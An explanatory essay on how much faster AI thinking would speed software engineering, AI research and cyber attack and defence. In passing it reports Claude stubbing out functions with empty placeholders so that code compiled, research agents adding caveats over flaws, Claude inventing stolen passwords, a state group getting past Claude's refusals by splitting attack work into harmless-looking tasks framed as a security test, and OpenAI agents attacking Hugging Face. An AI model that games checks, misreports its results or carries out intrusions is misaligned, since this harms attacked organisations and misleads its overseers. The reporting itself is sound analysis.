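The SIGOPS essay *Slow Software* argues that some software should take longer to write. It focuses on infrastructure, such as operating systems, storage and network routing, on which many other programs depend. Hardware, primitive tools and the need to deliver updates physically used to slow this work, and people usually spent longer on more important systems. Cloud computing and AI have removed most of these obstacles, so a programmer can now change a vital system as quickly as a trivial one.

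One example in the essay is a storage system that keeps copies of data on several machines. Programs that use it rely on its guarantees about when all the copies will agree, which are often complicated and poorly documented. An AI might make a change that breaks one of these guarantees without the programmer noticing, and many services could then fail together. The essay proposes adding deliberate obstacles for code that many others depend on, while letting AI produce prototypes and test scripts as fast as it can.

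The argument depends partly on what the slowness was for. If it gave people time to think, a fast AI needs much less of it. At k = 50, a week's delay gives the AI nearly a year to consider a design. But some faults appear only after weeks of real use, and thinking faster doesn't shorten that wait. The people who maintain the system also need time to understand it. So I think it makes more sense to slow the release than the writing. A company could let an AI write a new storage system in a day and still spend three months moving customers onto it, a few at a time.

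### Can tests replace human readers?

The Bun port added just over a million lines, too many for Sumner to review in the usual way. At 400 lines an hour, reading them would have taken one person more than a year of full-time work. He read parts of the code and checked that the reviewing copies were catching real errors, but he mostly relied on those copies and the tests. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the workflow that produced it instead of correcting each instance by hand.

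The result is good evidence that this can work for a port with excellent tests, but weaker evidence for other software. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and copies of one model may overlook the same mistakes. An AI may also follow an instruction literally but miss its purpose. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty placeholders, until he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

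A test can be wrong as well. One of Bun's tests required the program to report an error when it read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, because that depth used to exhaust its memory. The Rust version used less memory and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification is a way to prove that a program meets its specification for every allowed input, not just the ones in the tests. Take a program that finds the largest number in a list. It remembers the first number, goes through the rest, and replaces the remembered number whenever it meets a larger one. To verify it:

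1. Write down what the program may assume: the list isn't empty.
2. Write down what it must achieve: the answer is in the list, and no number in the list is larger.
3. Find a statement that stays true throughout, called an invariant. Here it is that the remembered number is the largest so far.
4. Prove that the invariant holds at the start, that each step preserves it, and that it gives the required result at the end.

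A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof that a program meets its specification, just as it checks the proof of a theorem. AI could therefore produce both the program and the proof at its own speed, and people would read only the specification.

Programmers already use a limited form of this. The Rust compiler accepts ordinary code only after establishing that it never uses memory after releasing it. In blocks marked "unsafe", which hold about 4% of Bun's Rust code, the programmer is responsible for part of that guarantee. The guarantee also covers only memory errors, and all 19 of Bun's known regressions got past the compiler.

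The hard part is writing the right specification. If step 2 required only that no number in the list be larger than the answer, a program could pass by always returning an enormous number. The proof's assumptions can also be wrong. The proof doesn't apply if another program supplies an empty list, and a proof about a bank's payments may rely on a storage system that doesn't work as specified.

A program can provably meet its specification and still do the wrong thing. The obvious specification for a port is that the new program must always do what the old one did, but proving that for Bun would have required the Rust version to keep the 128 bugs it fixed. For the bank's new feature, a proof that a frozen card makes no payments would prove the wrong thing if customers expect their subscriptions to continue.

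## AI research, which is digital but waits on computation

AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, and much of it is ordinary programming. But their tests are training runs, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to fit a large body of data. A small model may train in an hour. The longest runs take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

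### Where a fast researcher waits

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if it saw its training data in a different order. The project has four steps:

1. Idea: read earlier work and decide exactly what to change. This is all thinking.
2. Code: write the new version of the training program. This is nearly all thinking, apart from short tests.
3. Run: train one model with the change and one without. The researcher waits.
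4. Analysis: work out whether the difference is real and what to try next. This is thinking again, but an unclear result means another run.

If the thinking takes a person 50 hours in total, an AI that thinks 50 times faster (k = 50) needs one hour. The gain then depends almost entirely on the size of the model.

| Length of the run | Person's total | AI's total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 51 hours | 2 hours | 25.5 |
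| 50 hours | 100 hours | 51 hours | 2.0 |
| 3 months | 2,240 hours | 2,191 hours | 1.02 |

A fast researcher therefore has a strong reason to work with small models. But an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, or may even harm it, so someone eventually has to test the idea at close to full size.

A fast researcher could start other experiments while it waits, but those need chips too, and experiments already use most of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into final training runs and 90% into experiments.

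AI systems that do research also need chips to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Running a model very fast uses chips inefficiently, so a company that speeds up its AI researchers may leave them less computing power for their experiments.

### Three imaginary companies

How much would AI progress speed up if fast AIs did all the research? Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question by asking how much slower progress would be with slow researchers. They imagine three companies, which all get the same total amount of computing (an H100 is the Nvidia chip from the earlier examples):

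| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | today's median at a leading company | like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

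NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company once it has AI researchers who think 50 times faster, so that they experience 50 years of work in one calendar year. (The factor of 50 includes about 3 for working around the clock, which leaves at most 17 or so for faster thinking.)

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so they infer that it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who thinks that slow researchers would greatly reduce progress but fast ones wouldn't increase it much has to explain the difference.

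One explanation is that the inputs are out of balance. A wheat field yields very little with a hundredth of its usual water, but a hundred times the usual water hardly increases the yield. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that researchers have increased their computing power more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without any input ceasing to matter.

They also imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than people but have just as much computing power. For the aliens, a company of human researchers would be the AutomatedCorp. The aliens might wrongly believe that they were already using their chips about as well as anyone could. There seems to be little reason to assume that the gains from faster thinking stop at human speed.

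### The training run doesn't speed up

Commenters on the post objected that SlowCorp is slow for the wrong reason, since it couldn't complete an ordinary large training run. Such runs last longer than a week, and using ten times as many chips doesn't make them ten times shorter. One commenter proposed a fairer version, in which the staff have 50 years and 200,000 chips but work only one four-hour session a year. They do about as much thinking as SlowCorp's staff, but their training runs have time to finish between sessions, so this company would surely get a lot more done.

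Greenblatt and Lifland foresaw part of this and ask readers to ignore any advantage or handicap from the amount of machine time available. That simplifies the comparison, but a real company with fast AI researchers would get only one year of machine time for every fifty years the researchers experience, so a three-month run would feel like twelve and a half years to them.

The symmetry between slowing researchers down and speeding them up depends on w, the share of a project's time spent waiting. If researchers were 50 times slower, a project would take w + 50(1 − w) times as long as it does now. For researchers 50 times faster, the table uses the earlier speedup formula.

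| Waiting share w | 50 times slower thinking | 50 times faster thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | project takes 49.5 times as long | 33.6 times faster |
| 0.1 | 45 times as long | 8.5 times faster |
| 0.5 | 25.5 times as long | 2.0 times faster |

Slow thinking is disastrous in every row, so the intuition about SlowCorp is very weak evidence about the benefit of fast thinking. The aliens would gain a lot from human speed because they spend little of their time waiting for machines. If human researchers wait for half of a project's duration, the aliens wait for only 2% of it. Whether human researchers would also gain a lot from thinking faster depends on how long they wait, which AI companies could measure.

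The share of time spent waiting on computation isn't fixed, either. A company with fast researchers would reorganise its work around short runs. It could aim for smaller models, or keep improving one model through post-training, the shorter rounds of training that follow the main run. Chan and colleagues list post-training as a possible way around long runs, but know of no direct evidence on how much long runs would slow progress. A tenfold speedup is possible if a company can make its waits short enough, but the thought experiment gives no reason to think it can.

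### Fifty times as many researchers

AutomatedCorp also has 50 times as many researchers as NormalCorp, but extra researchers help less than extra speed because they duplicate each other's work and need somebody to divide up the tasks and combine the results. A thousand separate research groups might mostly rediscover the same few ideas.

Economists often represent this by raising the number of workers n to a power λ between 0 and 1:

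effective labour = n^λ

With λ = 0.4, fifty times as many workers provide 50^0.4, or about 4.8, times the effective labour. The original staff would achieve roughly the same by working five times faster. An exponent of 0.4 heavily discounts added workers, and seems to come from studies of human software teams. With an exponent of 0.7, the same increase in workers would match the original staff working about 15 times faster.

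Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the penalty for adding staff grows with company size. They use an exponent of 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp and 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp, so the fivefold and fiftyfold differences in staff are each worth about a factor of three.

Faster thinking avoids the penalty because it adds nobody to coordinate. At λ = 0.4, a company would need almost 18,000 times as many researchers to match making its existing ones 50 times faster. Copies of an AI might share what they know better than people do, which would raise λ, but nobody has measured λ for AI copies.

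### Can thought replace computing power?

The formula used earlier for AI and human effort in software also works here, with computing power for experiments and the amount of thinking as inputs and research effort as the output. The benefit of faster thinking again depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is high, researchers with more time to think can choose experiments so well that they need few of them, but if σ is near zero, even a very clever researcher has to test every idea.

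The table holds computing power at 1 and gives both inputs equal weight, which is only a guess. The last column combines a fiftyfold speedup with fifty times as many researchers at λ = 0.4, which gives about 240 times as much thinking.

| σ | Research effort with 50 times the thinking | With 240 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 18.6 | 82 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

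In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between computing and researchers from 2014 to 2024. Over those years, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond by buying much more computing per researcher, the two are good substitutes.

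Their basic model gives σ = 2.58 (top row of the table). Their other model counts experiments close to the size of the largest current AI models, and these experiments become more expensive as the AI models grow. It gives a σ statistically indistinguishable from zero (bottom row). The same 27 yearly observations therefore support either an enormous speedup or none, depending on the model used.

The second model also weakens Greenblatt and Lifland's reply about the ten-million-fold increase in computing. If the number of near-full-size experiments is what matters, that number may hardly have grown, because the AI models grew too.

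The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training computing. The later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing went into experiments suggests a very different ratio, though it may define experiments more broadly. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second model could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time.

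### Fifty-two times faster code

AI companies publish figures that seem to show research already speeding up dramatically. The most striking figure comes from Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing certain checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

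Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless finds no sustained doubling of overall progress. The two results are compatible, partly because the 52 measures how fast the improved program runs, not how fast Claude works or research advances. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was and isn't a real-world training speedup. The code for a company's largest models has far less waste to remove. If that code already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

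Training code is also only one part of the work. If Claude made a step that takes 30% of a project's time 52 times faster, the whole project would be only about 1.4 times faster. Each speedup to a program is also a one-off gain, so sustained faster progress needs a steady supply of them. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. Today's agents may pick the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easy improvements, very quickly and leave the rest to people.

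The other figures that companies report have similar limits. All those in the table are self-reported.

| Company | Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | merged code that Claude wrote | from a few per cent in early 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | lines merged per engineer per day | 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic | researchers' output with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | 4 times (median guess of 130 staff) |
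| Anthropic | research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August |
| OpenAI | share of research computing power spent on running coding models | 100 times as large after six months |

None of these figures measures progress directly. OpenAI's figure shows how much computing power it uses for AI help, not how much that help achieves. Anthropic thinks its staff's guess of a fourfold gain is somewhat too high, and that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain. It has also found that human code review now slows its work.

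Even if the guess were right, overall research might not have doubled. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. If researchers are given that weight and σ = 1, making them four times as productive multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. If σ = 0.5, research effort is multiplied by only about 1.3.

### When nobody supplies the score

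Anthropic's article also describes a longer project, in which Claude agents worked on using a weak AI model to supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the results of weak supervision and of training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 total hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. Many agents worked in parallel, so this doesn't show that any single agent was faster than a person. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which is the risk of relying on small experiments.

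People had chosen that problem and written the scoring rules. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents do research without a score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and separate credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

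The agents did all the engineering, including repairing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments. The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first ones, but dropped them after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers repeatedly warned them about serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying a different approach.

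More speed would hardly have helped. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent had discarded all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. Both spent less than half of their budget for running the model. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its whole budget in just over two days, but made many of the same mistakes and left nearly 100 hours unused.

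Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Some of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But the agents' habit of stopping early is clear from their logs, which don't depend on the grades.

The failure is weaker evidence about human-bounded AI. An AI with a good researcher's judgement would know that the paper wasn't ready, and at k = 50 it would have 300 days' worth of thinking time in the six days. It would then be limited mainly by how many experiments it could run in six days.

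### Does faster research feed on itself?

If AI improves AI research, the improved AI can do the next round of research better. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would be strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing. In their model, this happens when

r · e · c > 1

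The return to research, r, compares how fast algorithmic efficiency and research effort grow. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r is taken to be 1. The factor c is how much a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, rises as algorithms improve, and it is estimated at 6.5. The unknown factor e is how much research effort rises with each extra ECI point. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

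Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff are right that AI now makes them four times as productive, and it made no difference in February 2025, their productivity has risen by about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them more than nine times as productive. So the loop doesn't seem strong enough yet, even using a self-reported figure that is probably too high.

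Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Those values lower the threshold to between 8% and 13%, so 9% is no longer clearly below it. The average over sixteen points may also understate the recent gain. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026) write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

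An acceleration could also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it would probably come first in tasks that are easy to check, such as mathematics and software, while messier work improved slowly.

Part of the loop could operate even if AI never became smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates progress that lets AI do more kinds of research from progress that reduces the compute needed to run it. Human-bounded AI could still benefit from the second kind. If its research halved the compute each copy needs, the same chips could run twice as many copies. At λ = 0.4, though, doubling the copies adds only about a third to their effective labour, and they would all wait for the same chips for experiments.

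## Cyber attack and defence

Cyber attackers break into computers to steal data, spy on people or demand a ransom. They often get in through a flaw in software, such as a mistake that lets a stranger run commands on a company's server. In its yearly study of data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon (2026) found that 31% began with a software flaw. For the first time in the study's 19 years, software flaws were a more common starting point than stolen passwords.

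Finding a security flaw and working out how to exploit it is mostly thinking, and a test usually shows within seconds or minutes whether an idea works. Defenders can search for the same flaws just as fast, but they also have to install a fix on every affected machine, which can take weeks however fast they think.

### What each side has to do

| Side | Step | Mostly thinking? | What it waits for |
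|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Find a flaw | yes | short tests |
| Attacker | Turn it into a working attack | yes | short tests |
| Attacker | Get in and extend access | partly | the target's network, and sometimes its staff |
| Defender | Find the flaw | yes | short tests, or a report from outside |
| Defender | Write a repair | yes | short tests |
| Defender | Test the repair | partly | trials on many kinds of machine |
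| Defender | Install the repair | hardly at all | suppliers, maintenance schedules, customers |

A whole cyber operation can take a human expert weeks or months, according to *Introducing SOLVE+*, a post by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber security abilities. Once inside a network, attackers depend on machines they don't control, and moving too quickly may set off an alarm. But they don't need anyone's approval, and an attack that fails half the time may still be good enough.

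Defenders have to be more careful than attackers. Suppose a hospital's scanners run a faulty program. The manufacturer might write a patch in a day, but then has to test it on every model of scanner. The hospital may not install it until the end of the month, when it can spare the scanners for an hour. The law firm Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) lists old systems, patch backlogs and dependence on suppliers among the problems many organisations already have.

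### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between a working attack on a software flaw and the installation of its repair. If attackers need A days after the flaw becomes known, and defenders need R days, the window is:

E = R − A (or zero, if the repair comes first)

Suppose defenders install a patch after 30 days and attackers need 20 days to develop a working attack. The attackers then have 10 days to use it. If AI cuts their development time to 1 day, they have 29 days.

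Defenders can use the same AI, but it helps them less because they spend more of their time waiting. Suppose an attack takes 20 days, including 0.6 days of waiting, and the repair takes 30 days, including 25 days of waiting. If AI does the rest of the work 50 times faster, the attack takes about 1 day and the repair takes 25.1 days.

| Who has the fast AI | Attack works on day | Repair in place on day | Exposure window (days) |
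|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Attackers only | 1 | 30 | 29 |
| Defenders only | 20 | 25.1 | 5.1 |
| Both | 1 | 25.1 | 24.1 |

Giving both sides the same AI more than doubles the window. Making the AI think even faster would hardly change the window, because it approaches the difference between the two sides' waits, which is 24.4 days (25 − 0.6).

This assumes that both sides learn of the flaw at the same time. If defenders find and repair it before anyone else knows about it, attackers have no time to exploit it. A company that runs a program only on its own servers can do this, since it can install the repair before telling anyone.

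Defence is harder when the program runs on customers' machines, because releasing a repair also reveals the flaw in the old version. Suppose customers take the last 20 of the 30 days to install the repair, and attackers start work on the day of release. Attackers who need 20 days finish too late, but if they need only 1, customers are exposed for 19 days, even though the defenders found the flaw first. CISA (2026), the American government's cyber security agency, warns that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the flaw's exploitation.

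### How soon attackers use a flaw

Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, measures how long after a flaw's patch is released attackers start using the flaw. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the latest estimate at minus seven days, meaning that attackers now start an average of a week before the patch is released.

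The average can be negative only because of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before a fix exists. A few zero-days that attackers exploited secretly for months could lower it a lot. The average therefore doesn't show how quickly a typical attacker can turn a newly published flaw into an attack, which is the A in the formula.

Attacks can continue after a vendor releases a patch. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before a patch existed, and three more did so afterwards, according to Help Net Security.

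Most of the fall since 2018 probably has causes other than AI. Kutscher doesn't consider the breaches of 2025 a direct result of AI, and attributes most successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. Verizon's press release claims that attackers are using AI to shrink the time for defence "from months to mere hours", but its data end in October 2025, before the recent surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. More recently, Google disrupted the first known campaign to use a zero-day attack developed by AI, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*.

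Attackers have also become faster without thinking faster, by arranging deals in advance. Some groups specialise in breaking into networks and then pass their access to others, such as ransomware gangs. The median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) explains that the first group used to sell its access on underground markets, but now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

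### How long repairs take

Defenders have become slower to patch software. Verizon looked at flaws in CISA's catalogue of those known to be exploited, which are presumably the most urgent to patch. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the median time to fully patch one of these flaws rose from 32 days to 43 in a year. Across some 13,000 organisations, the share that were fully patched fell from 38% to 26%. The 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws that were fully patched, since most were not in the period.

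Verizon's 43 days and Mandiant's minus seven can't be combined into an exposure window of 50 days, because one figure is a median and the other a mean, they cover different flaws, and they are probably counted from different starting points. But attackers were already using every flaw in the catalogue, so any delay in repairing one left somebody exposed.

Verizon blames the slowdown on the number of flaws. According to Security Point Break (2026), organisations made 63.7 million repairs in 2025, about 30% more than the year before. But over the same period, the number of flaws on their machines rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million, counting a flaw once for each machine it affects.

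A rule from queueing theory, Little's law, shows how this happens:

open flaws = new flaws per day × average days each stays open

Finding flaws faster makes the backlog of unfixed ones longer if nothing else speeds up. A company that learns of 100 serious flaws a month and takes 43 days to fix each has about 140 open at any time. If AI helps people find 50% more flaws, the company will have about 210 open. To keep the backlog at 140, it would have to cut the repair time to 29 days.

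Part of the delay is a choice. In June 2026 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the most dangerous flaws much sooner and to put off less risky ones. According to iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days*, agencies have three calendar days to repair the affected equipment, disable it or take it off the internet. If an attack is ready after one day, a three-day deadline would leave equipment exposed for two days instead of 29. Disabling equipment doesn't require a patch, but a hospital can't disable its scanners as easily as an office can disable a spare server. In some cases, the directive also requires agencies to check whether an attacker got in before they patched the flaw.

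### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, has built practice networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. To take it over, an attacker has to complete 32 steps, starting with a survey of the network. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

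AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

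AISI's posts don't give the duration of the attempts, but the cost of a run allows a rough estimate. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for that model, so it can have written at most 3.4 million tokens. It must have read the rest, much of it presumably many times. At 50 tokens per second, writing 3.4 million tokens takes 19 hours. The run could have taken far less time, since part of the $85 paid for reading, but waiting for the network would add to it. Opus 4.6 might therefore have been much faster than a person or no faster at all.

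Suppose a cyber attack or defence task takes a human expert 20 hours, including one hour of waiting for the network. A mind of human ability running 50 times faster would need about an hour and 23 minutes, and it would need no skills that human experts lack.

Models also kept completing more steps as AISI raised the limit on their thinking towards 100 million tokens, and AISI expects further gains beyond that. By contrast, the two research agents gave up with half their budget unused. A cyber range gives much clearer feedback than a research question, because an attacker either has control of the next machine or doesn't.

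AISI also estimates models' 80% time horizon on self-contained cyber tasks. In November 2025 it thought this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The newest models' horizons are hard to measure. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours.

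Real companies are harder targets than these ranges. Nobody defends the simulated networks, and a model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. Every attempt also starts with access to the network, so the model doesn't have to break in. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study comparing agents with people, also calls for tests against defenders who fight back, although these cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

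### Thirty targets and a few human decisions

The best-documented case of criminals or spies using AI at this scale comes from Anthropic. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious use of its programming tool Claude Code. It traced the activity to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence works for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

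People chose the targets and built a system that used Claude to attack them. Claude is trained to refuse such work, so they split the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretended to be running a security test. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. It also wrote reports for the next stage of the operation.

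Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. If the remaining 10–20% of the work would take 10–20% of the time in a campaign run entirely by people, and that part didn't get any faster, the campaign could go at most five to ten times faster. The real limit is probably higher, because a decision that takes a few minutes may count as a large share of the work. But an attack loses much of its speed if it has to wait overnight for its organiser.

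At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day. A single copy of Claude generating 50 tokens per second could hardly write several requests each second, so several copies were presumably working at once. This means we can't use the request rate to work out how much faster than a human a single copy was.

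Claude also sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't exist, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Attackers lose time checking such claims. An AI with a competent person's judgement would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, so the case may understate what a fast human-bounded AI could do.

Almost everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which can see what Claude did but not everything the attackers did elsewhere. Anthropic also has a commercial interest because it sells Claude to defenders, but its admission that most of the attacks failed makes its account somewhat easier to believe.

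### How long intruders go unnoticed

Anthropic spent ten days investigating the campaign, closing accounts as it found them. Most defenders take longer than that just to notice an intruder. In the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, attackers had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them. For espionage, the median was 122 days. One piece of malware, BRICKSTORM, went undetected for an average of 393 days. Many companies delete their activity records after 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they can't tell how it got in.

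Long delays in attacks partly reflect what attackers want. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, but a spy wants to stay hidden and gains nothing by finishing in an hour if the burst of activity reveals the intrusion. This deliberate slowness is part of the share of time spent waiting, and faster thinking doesn't remove it.

A large group of agents can attack faster than people can work out who is responsible. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to METR's August report, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents were not identified as the probable attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

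### Why speed might favour attackers

Attackers have less to wait for than defenders, as the exposure window shows, and they need only one way in. A company that promptly repairs 99 of 100 flaws can still lose its data through the last one. Attackers also don't need a high success rate. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 30% of them has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. This calculation fails if the first attempt alerts the defenders, but an attacker could try five different companies instead.

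Mistakes harm defenders more than attackers. If an attack program crashes, the attacker tries again, whereas a bad patch can shut down a factory. Companies therefore have good reasons to test patches slowly, even when the patches take only minutes to write.

The people who handle reports of software flaws are already overloaded. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says that backlogs have forced some reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. Like human reviewers at software companies, the people who handle these reports limit how much a faster AI can speed up the work. A fast AI can send a hundred reports before someone has finished reading one, and some of the reports may be wrong.

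Attackers may also move from a first foothold to serious damage before a person can respond. An attack that takes an hour, for example, could be over before an analyst returns from lunch and sees the alert. CyberScoop reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks advises companies to become able to respond within minutes. Palo Alto Networks sells products for doing so, but the advice makes sense given how long people now take to respond.

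Price won't keep many attackers out. AISI estimates that one full run on its range costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so nobody can monitor how people use them or withdraw access. They are also weaker than Mythos Preview. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier, so an attack that costs about a dollar may often fail.

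### Why speed might favour defenders

However fast attackers think, they can't start looking for flaws in a program until it is released, so defenders can look first. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends using AI to check code before putting it into service. A flaw that a company fixes at that stage never has an exposure window. At k = 50, an AI could spend a subjective month attacking a new program and delay its release by less than a day.

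Owners also have better information. They can give an AI the source code, design documents and a complete network map, while an outsider may have to discover all of this without getting caught. They can test a copy of their system openly, too. AISI did this with its own systems, and every model it tried found weaknesses worth fixing. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Expert Insights, said government teams are finding flaws that "would have taken weeks or months to find".

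A repair can also protect far more people than a single attack harms. Once the maintainers of a widely used program fix a flaw, every user who installs the new version is safe from it. Attackers then need another flaw to target those users, and each one the defenders remove may make the next harder to find.

Detection involves shorter waits than repair. A fast AI could read a network's activity records as they arrive and cut off a suspicious machine within seconds. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists threat detection among the ways AI could speed up defenders' work. If a company stops the intruder at the first machine, it matters much less that the patch comes 43 days later. But an AI allowed to disconnect machines on its own will sometimes disconnect the wrong ones, and a company that requires a person to approve every disconnection loses much of the speed.

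Current evidence gives little indication of how a contest between fast attackers and fast defenders would go. The ranges measure attack without defence, and AISI's check of its own systems measured the search for weaknesses but not the time taken to repair them.

### A head start for defenders

An AI company that builds a model good at finding flaws can let defenders use it first. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AI tests* describes as a cyber security testing alliance with other companies, including rival AI labs. (The restrictions that companies put on models' cyber features belong with the safety of fast AI.)

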